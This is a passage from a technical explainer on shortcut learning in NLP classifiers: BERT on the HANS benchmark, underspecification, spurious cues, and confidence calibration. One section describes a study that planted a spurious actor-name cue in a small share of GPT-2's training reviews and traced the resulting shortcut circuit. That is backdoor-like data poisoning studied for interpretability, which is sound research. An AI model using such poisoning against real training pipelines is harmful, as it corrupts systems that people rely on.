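| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

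The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule. All three work well on MNLI, where far more pairs support them than contradict them.

A program wrote the sentences from templates. One template, for example, pairs the premise "The [noun 1] near the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", and the program fills the slots with words such as "lawyer", "actor" and "danced". Each heuristic gives the right label for five templates and the wrong label for five others. With 1,000 pairs from each template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

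McCoy and colleagues tried to limit the other possible explanations for a failure. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a model given "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" could reject the hypothesis as absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in every construction the templates require, since a classifier could misread "believed" followed by a clause if its training data had no examples of that construction. They also kept the three groups separate, so that lexical-overlap hypotheses are never unbroken runs of words from the premise and subsequence hypotheses are never complete constituents.

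HANS merges two of MNLI's three labels, neutral and contradiction, into "non-entailment", because it is often unclear which of the two applies. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. To score a classifier, the team took its top label and converted neutral or contradiction to non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of the two labels instead made little difference, because the models nearly always gave more than half the probability to a single label. Merging the labels before training did not help BERT either.

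### BERT's results

After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT-base reached 84% accuracy on that dataset. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on which label was correct.

| Heuristic | Pairs whose correct label is entailment | Pairs whose correct label is non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

A program that always answered "entailment" would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. BERT averages 55% over the six cells, but its scores don't fit random guessing, which would get about half of each column right. The three older models in the experiment did even worse on most non-entailment pairs.

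BERT's accuracy varied a good deal across templates. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge"). It scored 39% on conjunctions, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail that the actor saw the doctor. On clauses introduced by "if" or a similar word, it scored 49%. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail that the doctor resigned. It does not entail that the lawyer danced either, but BERT scored 0% on hypotheses of that kind.

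### What the human scores rule out

To check whether BERT failed because the HANS sentences are difficult, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of them to people. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%. Workers from the same online marketplace had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder than MNLI.

The crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. If awkward wording were the whole explanation, it should have caused mistakes on both kinds of pair, as it did for people. A reader who treated overlap in wording as a sign of entailment would make nearly all their mistakes on the non-entailment pairs, as BERT did.

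The 76% describes only attentive readers, though, because the team mixed ten very easy questions into each questionnaire and excluded another 105 participants who got any of them wrong. Even attentive readers can make this kind of error. When psychologists showed people the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

### Retraining BERT on the missing examples

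A low HANS score could mean that BERT cannot represent who did what to whom, or that training on MNLI did not require it to use that information. To find out which, McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 pairs from the same templates, none identical to a test pair, and added them to the roughly 393,000 in MNLI. After retraining on this mixture, BERT's accuracy rounded to 100% on each of the six parts of HANS. Its accuracy on MNLI was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before. BERT was therefore able to make the distinctions but had not learned to do so from MNLI alone.

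BERT might still have memorised the 30 templates. The team did five further runs, each time leaving six templates out of the training data and testing BERT on those six. Selected results are shown below in per cent.

| Template left out of training | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | Trained on MNLI and the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
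| "Probably the artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after "said that" and similar verbs | Non-entailment | 22 | 98 |
| Clause after "remembered that" and similar verbs | Entailment | 99 | 43 |
| Clause after "if", "unless" and similar words | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after "because" and similar words | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
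| Passive, hypothesis reverses the roles | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, hypothesis keeps the roles | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

The adverbs are the best example. BERT had not seen the template for either one, but it learned from the other templates to treat "probably" and "certainly" differently. Presumably it already had some representation of what these words mean, and training led it to use that representation.

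When the "if" and "because" templates were both left out of the same training run, BERT labelled nearly all the pairs from both as non-entailment. That label is correct for "if" but wrong for "because". BERT had stopped treating an embedded clause as true, whichever of the two words introduced it. A developer who checked only the "if" cases would have recorded a success.

In one run, all the passive examples in the training data were labeled "entailment", and BERT got every reversed passive wrong. In another, the only passive examples were reversed ones labeled "non-entailment", and BERT got every ordinary passive wrong. It had probably learned to associate passive premises with a particular label, a new shortcut that replaced the old one.

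McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentence pairs from outside HANS, written by another group, in which the hypothesis reverses the premise's comparison. For example, the premise might be "the cat is more cheerful than the dog" and the hypothesis "the dog is more cheerful than the cat". The extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the short non-entailment pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. They suggest that length matters because most HANS sentences are short.

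### Editing ordinary sentences instead

Other tests start from sentences that people wrote. A contrast set consists of ordinary test examples that have been changed slightly so that the correct label changes. The usual measure is consistency, the share of examples that a model labels correctly in both their original and altered forms.

Román Jaimes built a diagnostic test from 468 SNLI pairs that contained telltale phrases. GPT-5 mini, a chat model, edited each premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one example, the premise describes some boys jumping on a trampoline, and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside". Adding the word "inside" to the premise changes the correct label from entailment to contradiction. A classifier that ignores the premise must give both versions the same label, so its consistency is zero. ELECTRA-Small, after ordinary training on SNLI, reached 63.5% consistency.

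That figure shows that the classifier uses the premise in most cases but performs worse than its benchmark score would suggest. If it had matched its overall SNLI accuracy of 89.4% on these sentences, and its errors had been independent, its consistency would have been about 80%. Some of the gap may come from flaws in the edits, which language models both wrote and checked.

Stress tests add a distraction without changing the correct label. In a 2018 test described by McCoy and colleagues, Aakanksha Naik and colleagues appended the words "and true is true" to hypotheses from MNLI, which lowers the share of words that the premise and hypothesis have in common. *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with much the same design and more pre-training, scored 61.5% on this test after fine-tuning on MNLI, and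 59.2% on a similar test that adds an irrelevant negation. It scored 88.2% on a third test, where the only distraction is a difference in length between the two sentences, so extra words alone do little harm compared with lower overlap or an irrelevant negation.

### How later encoders score on HANS

BERT-base is now an old model, and the 2019 results are weak evidence about its successors. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They used two training programs, a widely used one and their own, which trained for four passes through the data. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, and a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on HANS.

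| Encoder | MNLI (standard program) | HANS (standard program) | HANS (own program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Larger models and better pre-training both raise HANS scores. So does longer fine-tuning, though it barely changes the larger models' MNLI scores. The two BERT-base results differ by 15 points, so a HANS score is not a fixed property of a model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that even copies trained with identical settings can differ widely. Recent figures are close to those from the standard program. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured 52.4% for BERT-base and 74.5% for RoBERTa-base.

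The improvement behind these averages was uneven. The RoBERTa model in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* scored 77.6% on HANS overall, but 99.7% on entailment pairs and 55.5% on non-entailment pairs. Almost all its errors were still non-entailment pairs that it labelled as entailment, as the heuristics predict. By heuristic, it scored 95.6% on lexical overlap, 68.1% on subsequences and 69.2% on constituents. Since it made hardly any mistakes on entailment pairs, it must have recognised fewer than 40% of the non-entailments in the subsequence and constituent groups. It had largely learned that word order matters, but it still usually accepted a clause as true because the clause appeared in the premise.

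DeBERTa-v3, a later encoder in the same line, seems to follow this pattern. Among the fine-tuned models that Gupta and colleagues considered accurate enough to deploy, the best scores were 98.9% on lexical overlap, 70.3% on subsequences and 71.2% on constituents, the last from DeBERTa-v3-large trained on SNLI. The same table lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, because the best scores on the three equal parts average 80.1%. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) lists a score of 79.1% for a model built on the large DeBERTa. None of these comparisons includes ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder released at the end of 2024, so it is unclear whether the newest encoders have passed 80%.

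### Does a low score identify the rule?

HANS sentences are stilted, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is grammatical but which few people would write. The 30,000 pairs also repeat 30 patterns with a small vocabulary. A HANS score therefore doesn't estimate how often a classifier will make mistakes on real text. Pairs that break the overlap rule are very rare in MNLI, so BERT could score 84% there while getting almost none of the HANS non-entailments right.

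Stilted wording alone does not explain the lopsided errors, because the entailment templates are just as unnatural and BERT labelled nearly all of those correctly. It could still contribute if strange input makes models more likely to choose "entailment". Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI examples on which their classifiers had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailment pairs and fell by 29 on contradictions, and RoBERTa's rose by 12 and fell by 8, which suggests that both models chose "entailment" more often when the input was hard to read. The team thinks the remaining overlap between the damaged sentences caused this shift, but a general tendency to choose "entailment" for strange input would produce much the same results on HANS.

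BERT's errors also don't match any of the three rules exactly. A model that strictly followed the lexical-overlap rule would score 0% on every non-entailment template, but BERT's scores ranged from 0% to about 50%. BERT also did better on constituents than on subsequences, although every constituent is a subsequence. In *LoNLI* (2021), another template-based test, DeBERTa also gave inconsistent answers to sentences from a single template. It is more likely that overlap raises the logit for "entailment" and that other evidence in the sentence sometimes outweighs this effect.

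Removing a cue and checking whether the prediction changes can show whether a model uses that cue. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this process. A language model read 5,000 MNLI examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never". Statistical checks narrowed these to ten patterns that were reliably associated with a label. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell significantly, they counted the pattern as one the classifier uses.

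BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Both relied on all three patterns that involved word overlap, this time in ordinary MNLI sentences. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Neither model depended on the tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplies the odds of contradiction in MNLI by ten. A cue can therefore be strong in the data without a classifier learning it. The method also has weaknesses. Six of the 100 rewritten examples that people checked no longer had the right label, and an edit often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit.

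The same procedure found no shortcuts in BERT classifiers trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. Thirteen words and phrases appeared with one label often enough to test, and removing them never made a significant difference. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the best sentiment classifiers scored at least 94.5% on every challenge set they tried. In a review, a word like "wonderful" is usually part of what makes the label correct, whereas the two sentences in an inference pair can share every word and the pair can still have any of the three labels.

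## Why does fine-tuning settle on a shortcut?

BERT could handle the HANS sentences once its training data included similar ones, so it had the capacity. Training on MNLI alone did not teach it to handle them, and much of the reason is how the loss adds up over the training examples.

### How much loss the overlap rule removes

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each of the three HANS heuristics. The counts in each row include those in the row below.

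| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Imagine a classifier that can detect complete word overlap but nothing else about these 2,419 pairs. At the start it gives each label a probability of one third. Each supporting pair then pushes the logit for "entailment" up, in proportion to the probability $1-p$ that the label still lacks. Each exception pushes the same logit down, in proportion to the probability $p$ that the label already has. The pushes cancel when

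$$2158\,(1-p) = 261\,p$$

which gives $p$ = 89%. The classifier now labels every one of these pairs "entailment" with 89% confidence. If it splits the other 11% evenly between the two remaining labels, it has removed 62% of its initial loss on these pairs. The rest of that loss, averaged over all 392,702 training pairs, comes to 0.0026. A classifier that mastered the grammar of the exceptions could gain no more than that on these pairs.

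A single exception produces a large gradient because the classifier gives its correct label so little probability. But exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the data. With 32 pairs in each training step, one appears about every 47 steps, among about 1,500 other pairs that change the same weights for other reasons.

A model can get 133 of the 261 exceptions right without using grammar. In these pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a second shortcut works: answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. Only the other 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, are evidence for anything better than these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues expect such pairs to be as scarce in any NLI dataset that crowd workers write in this way.

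Whether a model settles on a shortcut depends on its design as well as its training data. In the HANS experiment, SPINN, an older model that combines words along the sentence's grammatical tree, did better on the subsequence and constituent exceptions than two other older models trained on the same pairs. MNLI therefore contains some usable evidence against the heuristics, and SPINN's design helped it use that evidence.

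### Simple rules come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and to keep a simple rule that fits the data well enough. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is particularly harmful in language tasks. The argument is based on sensitivity, the number of single changes to an input that would change its label. Inference is highly sensitive, since inserting "not" or replacing one noun can turn an entailment into something else. Yet an ordinary dataset almost never contains two sentence pairs that differ by one word. A rule that ignores such small changes can therefore fit the data as well as the correct rule, and it is usually simpler. The argument is informal, because nobody has a precise measure of sensitivity for a sample of real sentences.

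Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, observed the bias in a Chinese dataset where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a word "biased" if it occurred at least three times and at least 80% of its occurrences had the same label. About 41% of the 238,766 training pairs contained such a word. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ERNIE, a Chinese encoder, with these pairs first, last or in random order. In every case, the loss fell faster on these pairs than on the others. But the threshold is low enough that, with two equally common labels, a word that occurs three times meets it by chance one time in four, so some of these pairs may have been easy for other reasons.

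Exceptions, by contrast, take a long time to learn. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for 20 passes through the data and tracked the exceptions, which were non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap. Training loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero. On unseen pairs, overall accuracy stopped rising after about five passes, but accuracy on the exceptions rose until about the tenth, as did HANS accuracy. Developers commonly stop training when overall validation accuracy levels off, which here would be before the model has finished learning the exceptions.

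### What pre-training contributes

Pre-training helps. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI from random starting weights, it scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9%, about chance, on HANS. The pre-trained version scored 84.5% on MNLI and 62.5% on HANS.

One possible explanation is that pre-training teaches a model enough English to handle constructions that the fine-tuning data never cover. To test this, the team removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the most word overlap. They counted 727 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, more than McCoy and colleagues found by their own method. Every model's HANS accuracy fell as more of the high-overlap pairs were removed, but not when equal numbers of random pairs were removed instead. After the team had removed 6.4%, most pre-trained models scored close to chance, like models without pre-training.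 Pre-training had helped the models generalise from a few exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut, but they still needed some in the fine-tuning data.

This also explains the uneven progress on HANS. Of the 727 exceptions, 85% involve lexical overlap, and few break the two narrower rules. Tu and colleagues' BERT-base scored 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences. Later encoders also improved most on lexical overlap.

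The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how hard they are. In a collection of 364,000 question pairs from Quora, 247 pairs use the same words but differ in meaning. On PAWS, a challenge set made up of such pairs, the pre-trained models scored between 36% and 43%, about the same as BERT without pre-training. The team then trained models on examples from the challenge sets themselves. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 21 words against 9 in HANS, and they can't be generated from a small set of templates.

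### A hundred copies of BERT

If the data barely favour the correct rule over the shortcut, small random differences in training might determine which one the model learns. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* reports fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The copies all started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final linear layer and the order of the training examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent across the 100 copies, and the HANS rows cover only pairs whose correct label is "non-entailment".

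| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – reversed passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On MNLI, pairs of fine-tuned BERT copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But when subjects and objects were swapped, one copy was always wrong and another was right two thirds of the time. Accuracy on lexical overlap cases ranged from 5% to 55% across copies, so the 16% from a single run in the original HANS study is weak evidence about BERT in general.

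According to the paper, the loss has many low points that are equally good for MNLI, and which one training reaches depends on chance. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that do well on lexical overlap lie in a different basin of the loss from those that fail. Two models share a basin if a path connects their weights without passing through a region of high loss. The two groups are therefore not just at different stages of the same training path.

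D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on unseen data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other kinds of data, and researchers cannot distinguish them with the usual test set. D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in medical imaging, health records, computer vision and language.

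They distinguish it from a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use the spurious cue. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspected of being cancerous, and an image classifier learned to rely on the ink. In the experiment on grading mathematics solutions, the user's opinion was also a structural cue, since a model that ignored it would have had a higher training loss. Repeating the training does not help with a structural failure, because every copy should have the same defect.

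Reliance on word overlap in MNLI is mostly a case of underspecification. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data did not lower BERT's accuracy on MNLI, so a better rule was available. Yet all 100 copies fine-tuned on MNLI failed on reversed passives. The model's own bias can lead every copy to the same shortcut even when the data don't require it.

### Where the shortcut sits in the network

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred a shortcut from a model's answers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced one inside a classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small decoder from 2019, to label short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced an actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then put each name into test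 reviews of both kinds. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over four training runs.

| Test review | Original name | Actor from positive reviews | Actor from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even a frequency of 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, had a clear effect. MNLI has ten times that many exceptions to the overlap rule, yet BERT largely fails to learn from them. The two experiments used different models and data, but the contrast suggests that rarity alone does not keep a model from learning a pattern. A name is a very simple cue, whereas the exceptions in MNLI have little in common except that grammar matters.

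To find which parts of the network were responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the classifier on a review containing a misleading name, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run, and measured how much the difference between the two label logits changed. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head mixes the tokens' vectors using its own weights. A few of these heads had most of the direct effect. The most important was in the last layer, and two weaker ones were in the layer before. These heads depended mainly on the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, and especially on the first feed-forward layer.

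The shortcut therefore works in two steps. Early in the network, the feed-forward layers add information about the actor to the vectors for the name. Near the end, a few heads attend strongly to those vectors and push the output towards the label associated with the actor. Because GPT-2 is a decoder, the label information at that point is based on only part of the text, which may not be true of an encoder such as BERT.

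Copying this circuit's activity from a run with the misleading name into a run with a neutral one reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Switching off the heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss came from negative reviews that named the actor associated with praise. This shortcut was largely separable from the rest of the classifier, but it was artificial and unrelated to the task.

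Shortcuts can also be based on a whole topic. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on several sets of customer reviews. Most of the reviews from the film site IMDB that mention music are positive. The team measured the difference in accuracy between reviews that mention music and reviews that don't, once for positive reviews and once for negative ones. The two differences were 12 points apart, which indicated a bias towards predicting praise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models give related words similar vectors, so that a link between "salsa" and praise extends to "Thai steak". In a model fine-tuned on shoe reviews, words for size, colour and style did form separate clusters. The evidence is mixed, however. When the team removed the minority label from the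 training reviews on a topic, the bias for colour rose from 1 point to 15, but the bias for music fell from 12 to 8.

### Which cues count as spurious?

An actor's name is plainly irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, but other cues are harder to judge. Most people would accept "amazing" as fair evidence of praise in a film review and distrust "not" as evidence of contradiction in NLI data, even though each is a single word that often occurs with one label.

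Gardner and colleagues reject the distinction. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task, because context can always reverse its effect through negation, sarcasm or metaphor. They call a task a competency problem if, for every word $x_i$ and each of $K$ labels $y$,

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

Any departure from this equality counts as spurious, including the one for "amazing". They accept that a company sorting reviews would benefit from using the word, but they object that such a correlation reflects how reviewers write, and so cannot show that a machine understands the reviews.

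They also show why real datasets break the condition. Suppose that a word is equally common with two labels, but that writers discard a fraction $r$ of the examples that combine it with the second label. For every example left with the first label, $1-r$ remain with the second, so the first label's share is

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If writers discard half, the share is 67%, no matter how many examples they produce. More data only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Under the strict statistical test that the team applied to SNLI, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if at least roughly 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is only 36%. Ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there" then count as artifacts.

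Models learn these weak cues too. The team gave one-word inputs to ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on SNLI. The 50 words most strongly tied to "entailment" raised that label's probability by 14.7 points more than the 50 least tied to it. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. However, single words are very unusual input, and a full sentence might override their effect.

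Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the definition combines two separate properties. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are associated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing that word never changes the label. The harmful cues, such as "subscription" in the customer-service example, are informative even though the label is invariant to them.

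A toy grammar shows how the two properties come apart. Half its sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, and half are positive. A number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, although the choice of food never affects the sentiment. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes this cue. The adjectives and negations would remain informative unless reviewers wrote "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was delicious", with the same balance in negative reviews. Real writers rarely do this, so Gardner and colleagues' condition almost always fails for reasons that have nothing to do with bias. Even if it held, changing the adjective or adding a negation would still reverse the sentiment.

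*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) adds that the argument against letting single words predict the label also applies to combinations of words. "Very good" can mislead a model in "not very good", just as "good" can. But a model can't learn anything from a dataset in which no combination of words predicts the label.

Eisenstein's test requires someone who knows the task well enough to say which changes should not affect the label. Eisenstein admits that it also fails to separate "amazing" from "not", because changing either word can change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such features by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is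 the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. Both probabilities are low for a director's name. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient, and Joshi and colleagues place word overlap in the same group.

On this account, "amazing" and "not" differ in degree. Adding "amazing" to a lukewarm review usually makes it favourable, whereas adding "not" to a hypothesis produces a contradiction only if the premise asserts what the hypothesis now denies. The correlations also differ in how well they hold in other data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions.

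A good classifier must therefore use negation and word overlap together with the rest of the sentence. This makes challenge sets harder to interpret, because a model can fail on HANS when the grammar is unfamiliar as well as when it relies on overlap. Joshi and colleagues compared accuracy on HANS non-entailments with accuracy on ordinary MNLI non-entailments in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. BERT-base scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MNLI, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. This suggests that high overlap alone seldom leads these models to the wrong label on ordinary sentences. The MNLI scores may still overstate how well they handle overlap, because about half of the non-entailments with complete overlap in the training data have negated premises, which a second shortcut can handle.

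## Why does a wrong label come with a high probability?

A shortcut explains why a classifier picks a wrong label, but not why it gives that label a probability of 95%. Some confident mistakes are unavoidable. If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions with 95% confidence and 950 are right, its confidence is accurate, even though 50 texts get a wrong label. The classifier is overconfident only if mistakes are more common than its confidence implies.

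### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{label is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test set can confirm this, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

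$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions (invented figures). It gives 80 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 72 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.65, and 10 are right. Accuracy is 0.90 in the first bin and 0.50 in the second, so

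$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{80}{100}\,|0.90 - 0.95| + \frac{20}{100}\,|0.50 - 0.65| = 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07$$

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have all its points on the diagonal. In this example, both points lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident in both bins. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few.

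### What a low ECE can hide

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 1.0 holds 50 predictions with confidence 0.82, 46 of them right, and 50 with confidence 0.98, 44 of them right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the first group is underconfident by 0.10 and the second is overconfident by 0.10. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but very narrow bins hold so few predictions that chance alone produces gaps. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while other teams use up to 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

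A low average error can also hide a small group of predictions whose confidence is badly wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. On 1,916 test pairs from a product dataset, the ECE was only 0.019, but in the worst bin the predicted probability and the actual frequency differed by 0.93. Given both figures, that bin contained at most about 40 pairs, and possibly only a few.

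Finally, a classifier can have an ECE of zero and still give confidence figures that are useless for finding errors. The classifier in the worked example was right on 82 of 100 predictions. If it gave all 100 a confidence of 0.82, its ECE would be zero, but the figure would not help anyone decide which predictions to check.

The Brier score avoids this problem. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A constant confidence of 0.82 scores 0.148, while the original, overconfident predictions score 0.129 because their confidence separates the safer predictions from the riskier ones. The Brier score combines calibration with this ability to separate, so a poor score does not show whether the calibration or the separation is poor.

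### The softmax compares only the listed labels

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a classifier can give "billing" 95% for a message that fits no label. With two labels, 95% means only that one logit exceeds the other by about 2.9. No probability specifically indicates that a message is unfamiliar. The closest output is 50% for each label, which is also correct for a familiar kind of message that goes to either department equally often. Ordinary fine-tuning does not teach a classifier to give even this output for unfamiliar text, because every training example has one of the listed labels as its correct answer.

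The logits come from a linear layer, so the difference between the logits of two labels $a$ and $b$ is a linear function of the summary vector $h$:

$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b)$$

The classifier's confidence grows with the distance of the vector $h$ from the boundary between the two labels. A vector on the "billing" side that lies much farther from the boundary than any training example therefore gets a higher confidence than the training examples do.

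Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general result of this kind. ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, and the logits there are

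$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

where $V$ and $a$ are fixed for that region. The difference between two logits is then $\alpha$ times a fixed number, plus a constant. Unless the fixed number happens to be zero, the difference grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every $x$, provided that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, a condition that practically any trained network meets. Dividing the logits by a constant does not help, since $\alpha$ eventually outgrows it.

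Some classifiers have low confidence on inputs far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, the logits depend on the distance from the input to each training example. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives almost equal probabilities to all labels when the input is far from every example.

The proof does not carry over directly to BERT. It needs inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that even images fail this condition, because pixel values have a maximum. BERT reads at most 512 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can multiply its input by a million. It also uses a smoother function than ReLU, and the original software passes the summary vector through another function, tanh, which keeps each of the 768 numbers between −1 and 1. The difference between two logits therefore has an upper limit:

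$$|z_a - z_b| \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{768} |w_{aj} - w_{bj}| + |b_a - b_b|$$

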